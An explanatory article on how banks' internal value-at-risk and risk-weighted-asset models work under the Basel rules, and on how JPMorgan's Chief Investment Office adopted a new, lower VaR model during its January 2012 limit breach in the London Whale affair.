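# Banks' internal risk models, JPMorgan's 2012 London Whale losses, and AI developers that assess their own risks

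## What do value-at-risk and risk-weighted assets measure?

Banks and their supervisors use value-at-risk (VaR) and risk-weighted assets (RWA) to measure how much risk a bank is taking. VaR is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. RWA is the sum of a bank's assets, each scaled by its measured risk, and it determines how much capital the bank must have. International rules have let large banks calculate both with internal models, which the banks build and run themselves.

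In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The press called the affair the "London Whale", after a London trader whose positions were enormous for his market. In January of that year, while the positions were growing, the unit responsible switched to a new value-at-risk (VaR) model that gave lower estimates of risk. Few cases of a bank measuring its own risk are as well documented. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) draws on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. The case is also relevant to AI developers, which now design and score their own tests of how dangerous their systems are.

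### Capital and risk-weighted assets

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with money it owes, mostly to depositors and bondholders, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called its capital. A bank with $100 billion in assets that owes $94 billion has $6 billion in capital, and it can lose that much before it owes more than it owns. Capital is invested in loans and bonds like the rest of the bank's funding, although people often say that banks "hold" it, as if it were cash in a vault.

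Regulators usually set capital requirements relative to a bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), a total in which each asset counts at a percentage that reflects its risk. The capital ratio is the bank's capital divided by its RWA. If regulators instead required capital equal to a fixed share of unweighted assets, a bank full of government bonds would need as much capital as an equally large bank full of loans to struggling companies. Bankers would then have a reason to prefer the loans, which pay more interest.

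Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $6 billion of capital and a required capital ratio of 8 percent. It holds $40 billion in government bonds with a risk weight of zero and $60 billion in company loans with a risk weight of 100 percent. The bank then adopts an internal model that cuts the risk weight of the loans to 50 percent.

| | Before | After the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $100 billion | $100 billion |
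| Weight on company loans | 100% | 50% |
| RWA | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| Required capital (8% of RWA) | $4.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Capital ratio with $6 billion of capital | 10% | 20% |

The new model doesn't change which borrowers will default. If it is right, the old requirement was higher than necessary. If it understates risk, the bank looks twice as safe as before and may pay out or lend against $2.4 billion that it still needs. The ratio is 20 percent in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the new model is more accurate or understates risk.

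For positions that it trades, a bank calculates RWA from a model's estimate of loss. The rules convert this estimate into a capital charge, then multiply the charge by 12.5 (one divided by 8 percent) to express it as RWA, so a charge of $80 million adds $1 billion to the total. A lower VaR in a capital model therefore lowers RWA, which reduces the capital the bank is required to hold.

### How a bank calculates VaR

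Every VaR figure comes with a period and a confidence level. At a confidence level of 95 percent, one-day VaR is the smallest amount for which the chance of losing more than that in a day is at most 5 percent. A bank with an accurate VaR at this level should expect to lose more than the stated amount on one trading day in 20, or about once a month. *A whale in shallow waters* (Valérian, 2017) describes VaR as the worst loss a portfolio would be likely to suffer over a given time with a given probability. Bankers describe it in similar terms, but "worst" is misleading because larger losses are expected from time to time.

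The simplest way to calculate value-at-risk is historical simulation. The bank calculates what its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each day of a past period, given that day's price moves. It then ranks the results from worst to best and counts from the worst until it has passed the allowed share of days.

Suppose a bank owns $500 million of shares that move exactly with the market, so a 1 percent fall costs it $5 million. The bank looks back over 40 trading days.

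| Rank | Fall in the market that day | Loss on today's portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | $14 million |
| 2 | 2.2% | $11 million |
| 3 | 1.8% | $9 million |
| 4 | 1.4% | $7 million |
| 5 | 1.2% | $6 million |
| 6 to 40 | smaller falls, or rises | less than $6 million, or a gain |

The loss exceeds $9 million on only two of the 40 days, or 5 percent of them, so the one-day 95 percent VaR is $9 million. This figure would be the same even if the bank had owned different shares, or none, during those 40 days. If the bank doubles its holding tonight, its VaR immediately doubles.

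JPMorgan used a slightly different method. An examiner from its main supervisor told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the bank averaged the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, roughly a year. Those 33 days are the worst eighth. If daily results follow a bell curve, their average lies about 1.65 standard deviations below the mean, as does the 95 percent cut-off. In the invented case, the worst eighth is five days, whose losses average $9.4 million, compared with $9 million by simple counting.

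JPMorgan used this number for its internal limits on how much measured risk a unit was supposed to take. It also published the number in its quarterly filings, known as Form 10-Q, so it was called 10-Q VaR. The VaR used for capital requirements was separate and stricter, with a ten-day period and a 99 percent confidence level. One portfolio could therefore have several VaRs at once, each correct by its own definition.

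### Credit derivatives

The portfolio that lost the money consisted of contracts on whether companies would pay their debts. The basic contract of this kind is the credit default swap (CDS), which works much like insurance on a bond. The buyer of protection pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. Both payments depend on a face amount named in the contract, called the notional. On a notional of $10 million, a spread of 1 percent costs the buyer $100,000 a year. If the borrower goes bankrupt and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller owes the buyer $6 million.

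Unlike insurance, the contract does not require the buyer to own the bond, and most traders do not wait for a default. If investors come to think a company is more likely to default, and the market spread on its debt rises from 1 to 2 percent, a contract that locks in protection at 1 percent becomes valuable, and the buyer can close it at a profit. The seller loses the same amount, even though no default has occurred. Traders say the buyer of protection is short credit risk, because the buyer gains when credit gets worse, and the seller is long.

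A credit index bundles many such contracts together. If it covers 100 companies in equal shares, one default costs the seller of protection at most 1 percent of the notional. Traders can also buy or sell protection on a tranche, which is a slice of the index's losses. A seller of protection on the 0 to 3 percent tranche pays for the first few defaults and can quickly lose the tranche's whole notional. Sellers on higher tranches pay nothing until losses exceed what the lower tranches cover.

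JPMorgan's unit was short when American Airlines filed for bankruptcy in November 2011, and by Valérian's account it made about $400 million. When Eastman Kodak filed two months later, the unit was long an index that included Kodak, and it lost around $50 million.

Notional is a poor guide to how much a trader can lose. A trader who is long $10 billion of an index and short $10 billion of the same index has a total notional of $20 billion but almost no risk, apart from the chance that a counterparty fails to pay. If the two indices are similar but not identical, the trader is exposed to changes in the gap between them, and the notional does not measure the size of that exposure.

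### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office and its portfolio

JPMorgan had more deposits than it could lend. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, from August 2012, quotes the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as saying the bank had about $1.1 trillion in deposits and $700 billion in loans. The Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the surplus in a portfolio of about $350 billion, largely government bonds and other highly rated securities.

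From 2007, a CIO team in London also traded credit indices to protect the bank against a general rise in defaults. Its holdings became the Synthetic Credit Portfolio (SCP), called "synthetic" because it took on credit risk through derivatives without owning the underlying bonds. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the SCP as a large portfolio of credit derivatives. It held both protection for the bank's loans and outright bets on bankruptcies, and Valérian found no document explaining how the two aims fitted together.

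The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises nationally chartered banks, was the main supervisor of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO). The traders worked in London, but the OCC was responsible for the CIO because it was part of JPMorgan's main US deposit-taking bank.

At the end of 2011, JPMorgan's management wanted the CIO to reduce its RWA before stricter capital rules took effect. The direct way was to close positions at a loss, but the CIO instead added long positions to a mostly short portfolio, expecting the two to offset each other. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the new positions did not match the old ones, so they added risks of their own. Between early January and the end of March 2012, the portfolio's notional value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

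JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on 10 May 2012, and its market value fell by about $14 billion the next day. By the end of the year the loss had reached at least $6.2 billion, about 4 percent of the portfolio's peak notional value. The loss never endangered the bank. JPMorgan Chase's *2012 Annual Report* shows an after-tax profit of $21.3 billion for the year, and the head of the OCC told Congress in June that the loss affected earnings but did not raise solvency concerns.

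Accounts differ on what kind of failure it was. Valérian describes a series of bad collective decisions and says that no dishonest trader was involved, unlike in the earlier scandals at Barings and Société Générale. The Senate subcommittee reports that traders hid substantial losses for months. These accounts can both be partly right, since the CIO's managers knew of the trading strategy and the traders hid losses through the values they later put on the positions. Valérian's account matters more for risk measurement, because the positions that caused the losses were on the books and available to the bank's models.

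### What VaR leaves out

An ordinary VaR does not depend on the size of the losses beyond the cut-off. If the worst day in the invented list had cost $140 million instead of $14 million, two days in 40 would still exceed $9 million, and VaR would still be $9 million. JPMorgan's averaging was somewhat better because it included the worst days, but the extra $126 million, spread over 33 days, would raise the figure by less than $4 million. Because of this insensitivity to large losses, regulators later chose expected shortfall, which averages the losses past the cut-off, to replace VaR in the capital rules.

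VaR also leaves out the cost of closing a very large position. Historical simulation applies past price changes to today's holdings as if the holder could trade at those prices without moving them. That assumption is reasonable for $500 million of shares in big companies, but it was unreasonable for the SCP. When the CIO's traders estimated the cost of closing part of the portfolio in late December 2011, their highest figure was $516 million, for 35 percent of it. Valérian attributes this to a shallow market in which, he writes, four US banks held 90 percent of the contracts and JPMorgan was the largest participant. The 90 percent looks high, given how much European banks dealt in credit derivatives, and he concedes that the CIO's emails never mention shallowness as the reason. Still, it is hard to see what else would make closing the position so expensive.

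VaR also depends on the data window. A model that looks back 264 days reflects only the market moves of those days, so VaR is low after a quiet year, even if the calm is fragile. In early 2012 credit spreads narrowed by more than the bank had experienced since it set up the SCP, according to Valérian, so even a window covering the portfolio's whole life would have included no rally of that size. The narrowing also built up over weeks, and a one-day measure gives little idea of the total loss from a long run of losing days.

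For the SCP, the last two gaps were the same problem. Its notional was about $4 billion at the start of 2011 and grew to $51 billion during that year. Much of the price history in the model's window therefore came from a time when the CIO was a far smaller participant in the market. By March 2012 the CIO's own trades were large enough to move prices, and no past year of data could show how the market would behave with $157 billion of the CIO's positions in it.

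## Why did regulators let banks calculate their own capital requirements?

The first international capital rules set fixed risk weights rather than letting banks measure their own risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which then brought together central banks and supervisors from twelve rich countries, published the rules in 1988 as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, known as Basel I. Each asset counted at 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent of its value, and international banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of the weighted total. The Committee cannot make law, so each country wrote the agreement into its own rules.

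A supervisor could easily check these weights against a bank's accounts, but they were crude, and the Committee admitted to "broad-brush judgements". Home mortgages counted at 50 percent and company loans at 100 percent, so a loan to a company close to bankruptcy needed the same capital as a loan to the safest company in the country. Government bonds from any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, could count at zero. That included Greece, which in 2012 imposed losses of more than half the face value on its private bondholders. Bankers could seek more income without more capital by lending to the riskiest borrowers within each class.

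Basel I also dealt mainly with credit risk, the risk that a borrower fails to pay. It had no general charge for market risk, the risk that prices move against a bank's positions, although large banks were trading more and more. In April 1993 the Committee proposed adding a charge for market risk, calculated with another set of fixed formulas.

### Why the Committee accepted internal models

The banks disliked the new formulas, partly for good reasons. According to the Basel Committee's *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995), they complained that the formulas didn't reward them for measuring risk better and gave too little credit for diversification. They also objected to the cost of running two sets of calculations, one for the regulator and one for themselves.

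A bank that owns both shares and government bonds often gains on one when it loses on the other. A formula that calculates a charge for each holding and adds the two gives no credit for this diversification. Historical simulation accounts for it automatically, because the model reprices both holdings on the same past days.

In the second half of 1994 the Committee tested banks' models by having fifteen large banks calculate the ten-day, 99 percent VaR of the same invented portfolio of about 350 positions. Their raw answers differed widely. After the Committee allowed for misread instructions and different treatments of options, slightly more than half of the answers were fairly close together. Much of the remaining spread came from defensible choices. Some banks used a few months of past prices and others used several years, and they combined the risks of shares, currencies and interest rates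 in different ways.

The Committee found these results reassuring enough to go ahead, but they were weak evidence that the banks' estimates were accurate. The exercise measured whether fifteen banks agreed with one another, and they could all have agreed on a figure that was too low. It also didn't test whether banks would understate their risks to reduce their capital requirements, because no bank's capital depended on the answers.

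Once capital requirements depended on the models' results, a bank would gain from a low number. The Committee warned in the same paper that models must not introduce a bias towards less rigorous assumptions, and it set some of the assumptions itself. Every bank would use a 99 percent confidence level, a ten-day period and at least one year of price history, and would update its data at least every three months. Each bank would still choose its method and most of the details that determine a VaR figure.

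The Basel Committee also used lower capital charges to encourage banks to choose internal models over the standardised method. In December 1996, it reported estimates, based on major banks' actual portfolios, that models would generally produce lower charges (Basel Committee, 1996). It considered this appropriate because the models recognised diversification and the saving encouraged banks to build good ones, but a bank could also get the saving by building a model that understated its risks.

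Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave the best reply to this worry in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*. They pointed out that banks had to use the same models to manage their own trading. A bank's managers want to know how much they could lose, so their interest in an accurate figure may be close to the supervisor's. This is plausible for a chief executive but less so for the head of a trading unit whose VaR limit caps the size of its positions, because a lower VaR figure lets the unit take larger positions.

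American regulators went further than the Committee and left out the standardised alternative for general market risk. From January 1998, any US bank with trading positions above $1 billion, or above 10 percent of its assets, had to use its own model to calculate its capital requirement for this risk. Hendricks and Hirtle counted seventeen commercial banks that the rule covered, which held nearly 98 percent of trading positions at US commercial banks. The sums were modest at first. Hendricks and Hirtle estimated that general market risk would add between 1.5 and 7.5 percent to the required capital of a handful of large banking companies.

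### The 1996 formula

The Committee adopted internal models in January 1996, in what bankers call the Market Risk Amendment. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) gives the charge as the higher of two amounts:

- yesterday's VaR
- the average VaR of the last 60 trading days, times a multiplier of at least 3

Both use the ten-day, 99 percent VaR. Banks could calculate a one-day figure and multiply it by 3.16, the square root of ten. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $20 million therefore had a ten-day VaR of about $63 million. Its charge was about $190 million, which added about $2.4 billion to its RWA.

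The previous day's VaR determined the capital charge only if it was more than three times the recent average, which Hendricks and Hirtle expected to happen rarely, if ever. In practice, the charge was a multiple of the 60-day moving average of VaR. If a bank doubled all its positions overnight, its charge would rise by a sixtieth of the old level each trading day and take almost three months to double. A new model that halved VaR would lower the charge over the same period.

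The multiplier was the most disputed part of the rules. Some banks argued that their models were precise and that a bank with a proven model deserved a multiplier of one. The Committee answered that large price moves are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that volatility can change abruptly, and that models don't capture intraday trading or exceptional events. Hendricks and Hirtle added that even a perfect VaR would be too small a capital requirement. A bank with capital equal to its ten-day, 99 percent VaR should expect to lose more than that in one ten-day period out of 100, or about once every four years.

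Regulators could instead have asked for a far more extreme estimate, such as the loss a bank would exceed once in 100,000 periods. Hendricks and Hirtle rejected this as false precision, because nobody has enough data to check such a figure. The Committee chose the multiplier of 3 by judgement and supported it with banks' stress tests and past trading results.

A multiplier is a reasonable allowance for weaknesses that all the models share, but it doesn't correct for differences between them. If one bank's model gives half the true VaR, that bank has half the capital it should have, whether the multiplier is 3 or 10. The Committee relied on backtesting to deal with that problem.

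### Backtesting

Each day the bank compares its one-day, 99 percent VaR with the profit or loss that follows. A loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), banks count the exceptions from the previous twelve months, or about 250 trading days, every quarter. An accurate model should produce two or three in that time. The capital charge uses ten-day VaR, but the Committee chose one-day figures for backtesting, partly because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison.

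| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

In the yellow zone, the higher multiplier applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the multiplier rises automatically except in extraordinary circumstances, and the bank must start improving its model immediately.

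If each day is independent and has the same probability *p* of an exception, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 1 percent, and the chance of zero to four exceptions, the green zone, is 89.2 percent. A correct model leaves the green zone the other 10.8 percent of the time, or about one year in nine. A model with twice the intended exception rate has a *p* of 2 percent and stays in the green zone 43.9 percent of the time.

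Moving the boundary would not help much. If yellow began at seven exceptions, a correct model would leave the green zone only 1.4 percent of the time, but the model with twice the intended rate of exceptions would stay in it 76.4 percent of the time. One year of data contains too few exceptions to tell the two models apart. The Committee chose three zones instead of a single pass mark because it knew this.

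If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank with a doubled exception rate reports a VaR only about 12 percent too low. The estimates below use the Committee's probabilities to show what a bank would gain from errors of different sizes. They assume a bell curve and supervisors who always apply the higher multiplier.

| True exception rate | Reported VaR as a share of accurate VaR | Chance of staying green | Average multiplier | Capital charge compared with an accurate model |
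|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 89% | 3.05 | 100% |
| 2% | 88% | 44% | 3.32 | 96% |
| 3% | 81% | 13% | 3.63 | 96% |
| 5% | 71% | 0.5% | 3.94 | 91% |
| 12% | 50% | almost none | 4.00 | 66% |

The design handles modest errors better than its statistical weakness suggests. A bank that understates its VaR by a fifth reduces its capital charge by only about 4 percent, because the multiplier usually rises. The penalty is too small when errors are gross. A bank that reports half its true VaR should have about 30 exceptions a year and would reach the red zone within months, but the multiplier stops at 4, so its charge would still be a third too low. In such cases the count of exceptions is useful mainly as a warning to the supervisor. Only the supervisor can correct the shortfall, by making the bank fix its model or forbidding it to use the model to calculate capital.

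The required backtest can also miss serious errors. Because it covers a bank's trading as a whole, it may produce no exceptions even when the VaR of a relatively small unit is badly wrong. The Committee thought backtests of separate trading units particularly valuable, but it recommended them as extra evidence for a bank already in the yellow zone. The test also counts exceptions without regard to their size, so a loss of ten times VaR counts the same as a loss of $1 more than VaR, although the Committee told supervisors to be more concerned about the larger one.

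### Precommitment, the alternative

While the Committee was working on its formula, two economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed that each bank name its own capital requirement and pay a penalty if its losses exceeded that amount (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1995, *A pre-commitment approach to capital requirements for market risk*). The regulator would then not have to judge whether a bank's model was right. In July 1995 the Federal Reserve asked for public comment on the idea in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995).

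A bank would commit an amount of capital to its trading for a set period, perhaps three or six months. If its cumulative losses over that period exceeded the amount committed, the regulator would impose a fine, a higher capital requirement or restrictions on trading, and the penalty would increase with the excess. A bank that committed less would need less capital but would be penalized more often.

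Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank 2 cents over six months, and the regulator fines the bank $2 for each dollar of loss above its commitment. Committing one more dollar costs the bank 2 cents and saves it $2 if losses exceed the commitment. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a loss is above 1 percent, so the bank raises its commitment until the chance falls to 1 percent. The regulator gets the 99 percent coverage it wants without examining the bank's model, but it needs to know the bank's cost of capital to set the fine. If the true cost is 4 cents, the bank will stop at a 2 percent chance.

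The Federal Reserve saw another advantage in having managers choose a commitment, because they would consider what they knew about their traders and controls as well as the model's output. Much of a bank's safety depends on how quickly its managers cut losing positions, which VaR does not measure. The Federal Reserve also acknowledged that, under the alternative, backtests of a 99 percent VaR had little power to detect models that substantially underestimated losses.

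The scheme's difficulties came from the penalty. A fine does little to deter the owners of a bank that is about to fail, since they will lose their investment anyway. Depositors with government insurance have no reason to restrain such a bank either. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, analysed how this insurance affects the risks a bank chooses under the scheme. A fine also arrives just after a large loss, when the bank can least afford it. The Federal Reserve wanted the right to waive penalties in a market crisis, but asked whether banks that expected a waiver would still name honest figures.

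It also asked whether trading profits and losses were transparent enough for supervisors to know that a bank had broken its commitment. The CIO's traders hid losses, which suggests that they were not always transparent enough, and a fine for large losses would have given staff another reason to misstate the value of their positions. Backtesting has the same weakness, because an unrecorded loss is not counted as an exception.

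The New York Clearing House, an association of large banks, piloted precommitment, but regulators never adopted it. Precommitment's strength was that it directly attached a cost to choosing a low number. Under the 1996 formula, a bank got the lower capital charge first and was penalized only if exceptions followed.

### From Basel II to Basel 2.5

The 1996 rules included one safeguard that did not depend on a bank's model. For specific risk, the risk that news about a single company moves the price of its shares or bonds, the modelled charge could not fall below half of the standardised one. Banks asked the Basel Committee to drop this floor, and in 1997 it did, as Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A* records. The Committee's *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* instead applied a larger multiplier, 4, to the model's own estimate of specific risk until a bank could show that its model captured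 defaults and other sudden events. Twenty years later, the Committee again set a minimum based on the standardised approach, called the output floor.

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), known as Basel II, extended the use of internal models to loans. A bank with approval for the internal ratings approach estimated each borrower's probability of default. In the advanced version, it also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The Committee's formula then turned these estimates into a risk weight.

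This corrected the crudest feature of Basel I, since a loan to a weak company now required more capital than a loan to a strong one. It also gave banks another estimate they could lower to reduce their capital requirements. For a loan to a large company, on standard assumptions about its length and the loss after default, the formula gives a risk weight of about 92 percent if the bank estimates the yearly probability of default at 1 percent, and about 70 percent if it estimates 0.5 percent.

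Supervisors can test a bank's estimate of a default rate far less often than a VaR, because they learn the actual rate only once a year. If a bank estimates a rate of 0.5 percent for a portfolio of 200 loans, it expects one default a year. If the true rate is 1 percent, there is still a 40 percent chance of seeing no more than one default in a year. Testing is even harder in practice because defaults come in clusters, and a run of good years can make almost any estimate look prudent.

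The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 exposed the trading rules first. Many banks' trading losses were much larger than the capital that the 1996 formula had required, partly because their models had been looking back over a calm period. In July 2009 the Committee agreed on a set of repairs known as Basel 2.5, with three new charges:

- *Stressed VaR* is the same ten-day, 99 percent calculation for today's portfolio, but with prices from a year of severe market stress. Banks add it to the ordinary charge, with its own multiplier of at least 3, so a quiet year no longer lowers the whole requirement.
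- The *incremental risk charge* covers defaults and credit downgrades in the trading portfolio. It uses a one-year period and a 99.9 percent confidence level, since a default is too rare and sudden for a ten-day VaR to capture.
- The *Comprehensive Risk Measure* (CRM) covers tranches of credit indices and the positions that hedge them, also over one year at 99.9 percent. It counts every kind of price risk in these positions and has a low floor linked to the standardised charge.

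All three still came from the banks' own models. The CRM was the most demanding, because it required a bank to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years loss on contracts that had existed for about ten years. Banks that used it also had to run the stress tests described in the Basel Committee's *MAR99 Application guidance* (2019). The SCP held the kind of position the CRM was meant for, and JPMorgan's CRM estimate for the portfolio became one of the warnings of early 2012.

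The United States was slow to adopt these changes. *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2011), from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC (the federal deposit insurer), was still a proposal in January 2011. The agencies approved a final rule in June 2012, and it took effect in January 2013. So while the CIO's positions were growing in early 2012, JPMorgan was preparing for Basel 2.5, but the 1996 rule still applied.

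### Approval and validation

No formula could make a model safe if it was built or run dishonestly or carelessly, so the Committee also set conditions on how banks built and ran their models. The text of the Amendment published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution where the Committee meets, let a bank use its model to calculate its capital requirement only with its supervisor's explicit approval. The model needed a record of reasonable accuracy. A risk control unit independent of the traders had to design and run the system and report directly to senior management.

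Several conditions concerned changes to a model. The bank's internal auditors had to review its risk management regularly, ideally at least once a year, and check how the bank validated any significant change in how it measured risk. A qualified group independent of the trading area had to validate the formulas. The relationship between trading limits and the model had to be "consistent over time", which is hard to reconcile with replacing a model to bring a unit back under its limit.

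The 1996 US rule included similar standards. According to Hendricks and Hirtle, banks needed independent validation of their models, a risk control unit fully independent of the business, and an independent audit of the whole process. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve added joint guidance on model risk, in which they asked banks to have models validated by people with no stake in the result. It covered models used for internal decisions as well as those used for capital.

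The final US version of Basel 2.5, as published by the FDIC, requires a bank to get its supervisor's written approval before using a model to calculate market-risk capital. The bank must also promptly notify the supervisor of any change that would materially alter its risk-weighted assets. A separate part of the rule covers control, oversight and validation.

Banks needed their supervisor's approval only for models that determined capital. The Committee had said in 1995 that banks could use different parameters for their internal risk management, and many did. The VaR that JPMorgan reported in its 10-Q came from a model of this internal kind. If a bank changed only its internal model, its own reviewers had to approve the change. The supervisor could ask questions but had no formal decision to make.

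## How did JPMorgan's investment office change its risk model in January 2012?

Weeks before the breach in January, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) was counting on new models to lower its measured risk. In 2011 the bank's management ordered the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA). According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, on 22 December 2011 CIO staff set out a plan by email to cut RWA by $13 billion, and they expected $7 billion of that to come from changing models.

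At a required capital ratio of 8 percent, the whole plan would free about $1 billion of capital, and the model changes alone would free $560 million without the CIO having to sell anything. A bank is entitled to correct a model that overstates risk, and some of the $7 billion reduction from the model changes may have been justified. But the CIO's staff now needed the new models to lower RWA, because the plan would fall short if an analyst found that a better model would raise it.

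The choice of calculation greatly affected the risk-weighted assets (RWA) of the Synthetic Credit Portfolio (SCP). The Chief Investment Office (CIO) calculated the portfolio's RWA as $20.9 billion on 16 January 2012, according to internal papers that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published with its hearing record. The bank's quantitative research group, which was outside the CIO, had given an average of $40.3 billion for December. The dates differ, and some positions the CIO added in between may have offset older ones. Still, the $19.4 billion gap was larger than the whole reduction the CIO had planned in December, and the portfolio was growing at the time.

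### The new VaR model

Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst at the CIO, built the new value-at-risk (VaR) model for Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the SCP's traders. Hagan had never designed a VaR model before. The Basel Committee's 1996 condition that a model's designers be independent of the traders did not apply, because Hagan's model was for the 10-Q VaR, not for capital requirements.

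CIO staff called the new method "full revaluation", which means recalculating the price of every contract for each past day's market moves. A common shortcut is to calculate a position's loss on a small market move and scale it up for larger moves. This works well for shares but badly for tranches, which made up part of the SCP.

Suppose a bank has sold protection on the lowest tranche of an index, and a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the index spread costs it $1 million. With the shortcut, the bank would estimate that a rise of a full point costs $10 million. Full revaluation might give a loss of only $7 million, because investors would by then expect defaults to use up most of the tranche, so further rises in the spread would add little to the loss. For a seller of protection on a high tranche, the shortcut usually underestimates the loss from a large rise in spreads, because the position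 barely reacts to a small change but can lose heavily in a large one.

Full revaluation is therefore the better method in principle, provided the bank has good price data and pricing formulas. But switching to it can raise or lower VaR, so the switch doesn't explain why the CIO's VaR fell by half. Hagan's model also ran on spreadsheets, and an error in one of them lowered the result.

### The breach of 16 to 19 January

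The CIO's VaR rose steadily from the end of December. In an email about the breach, included in the exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a staff member attributed the rise to the London credit tranche portfolio. The traders had been adding long positions in CDX.HY, an index of credit default swaps on North American companies with low credit ratings, "to balance the book" against its older short positions.

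If the new trades had offset the old ones as the traders intended, a good model should have shown VaR falling or at least holding steady. From the increase, the traders could have concluded either that the model did not account for their hedges or that the hedges were poor and the portfolio was becoming riskier. Someone had to find out which explanation was right before the CIO could safely switch to a model that produced a lower VaR.

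From 16 to 19 January, the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million, and JPMorgan as a whole exceeded its limit of $125 million. The two limits could be so close because diversification usually keeps a whole bank's VaR well below the sum of its units' VaRs. But the CIO had become such a large part of the total that its traders could put the entire bank over its limit.

According to JPMorgan's March 2012 slides on market risk limits, a unit that breached a limit had to take immediate steps to reduce its exposure unless everyone who had set or accepted the limit gave a one-off approval. So the CIO could either cut its positions or ask for permission to stay above the limit temporarily.

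JPMorgan temporarily raised its bank-wide value-at-risk (VaR) limit from $125 million to $140 million, with the approval of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The bank's rules allowed this. A short extension can be reasonable when a unit needs time to reduce a position in an orderly way, but traders in the Chief Investment Office (CIO) did not use the time to reduce theirs. The CIO's reported VaR was above $115 million on 26 January and later reached $132 million.

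The CIO's staff expected the new model to solve the problem. On 9 January, a week before the breach, one of them wrote in an exchange about the bank's VaR that "Pat's model" gave a figure in line with a VaR of 70, and hoped for its approval "as we speak", so they knew roughly what number they would get. In an email about the figures for 26 January, the writer estimated that the new method would reduce the CIO's VaR to about $76 million. The writer expected final approval the following Monday and concluded that "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday."

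### How the Model Review Group approved it

JPMorgan's Model Review Group had to approve the model before the CIO could use it. The group did not work for the CIO, so it had the independence that regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk had asked for. But the CIO was pressing it for a quick decision while the breach was under way. In one internal email from January, the writer mentioned a "dual plan", probably the temporary limit and the new model, and advised a colleague to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR". QR was the quantitative research group, which had calculated the higher RWA figure for December.

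The group approved the model on 30 January, the Monday the CIO had been expecting, after seeing little backtesting. Its approval included action plans for further work on the model, which the CIO did not finish. A reviewer can sensibly approve a model that still needs minor repairs, but here the bank began to rely on the lower figure at once and then had no strong reason to complete them.

More backtesting would have been especially useful because the two models' estimates differed so much. With a 95 percent VaR, a bank should expect 12 or 13 exceptions in 250 trading days. If daily results followed a bell curve and one of the two models were exactly right, the two models would have very different expected numbers of exceptions in a year.

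| | Exceptions with the old model | Exceptions with the new model, at half the VaR |
|---|---|---|
| If the old model is right | 12 or 13 | about 51 |
| If the new model is right | about one in eight years | 12 or 13 |

If the old model gave twice the true VaR, the CIO's losses would almost never have exceeded the model's figure, and a year of the CIO's records would have shown this. The new model was just as easy to test. Over 50 trading days, losses should have exceeded its VaR on two or three days if it was right and on about ten if the old model was right. A reviewer who rejected it after six or more such days would have been wrong about 4 percent of the time, whichever model was right.

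Real results are less tidy than this because bad days come in clusters. The group would also have needed the portfolio's positions on each past day to run the new model, and honest records of daily profit and loss. Even so, JPMorgan's reviewers had a far easier task than the Basel Committee's. The Committee's difficulty with backtesting was that a year of data often can't reveal an error of about a tenth in a 99 percent VaR, while the reviewers had to detect a twofold difference in a 95 percent VaR.

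### Why the unchanged limit mattered

When the new model replaced the old one, the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million with the same positions. This took the CIO from $37 million over its $95 million limit to $29 million under it. Someone at the bank suggested cutting the limit to $70 million to go with the new model, which would have left $4 million of room, but JPMorgan kept it at $95 million.

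One of the CIO's risk officers estimated, as a rule of thumb, that each additional $1 billion of one credit index added about $1 million to VaR under the old model. If the new model halved this as well, the same position would add only about $0.5 million. The last column of the table is an illustrative calculation on that basis.

| | CIO VaR | CIO limit | Room under the limit | Change in the index position that would bring VaR to the limit |
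|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | $132 million | $95 million | −$37 million | sell $37 billion |
| New model, limit unchanged | $66 million | $95 million | $29 million | buy $58 billion |
| New model, limit cut to $70 million | $66 million | $70 million | $4 million | buy $8 billion |

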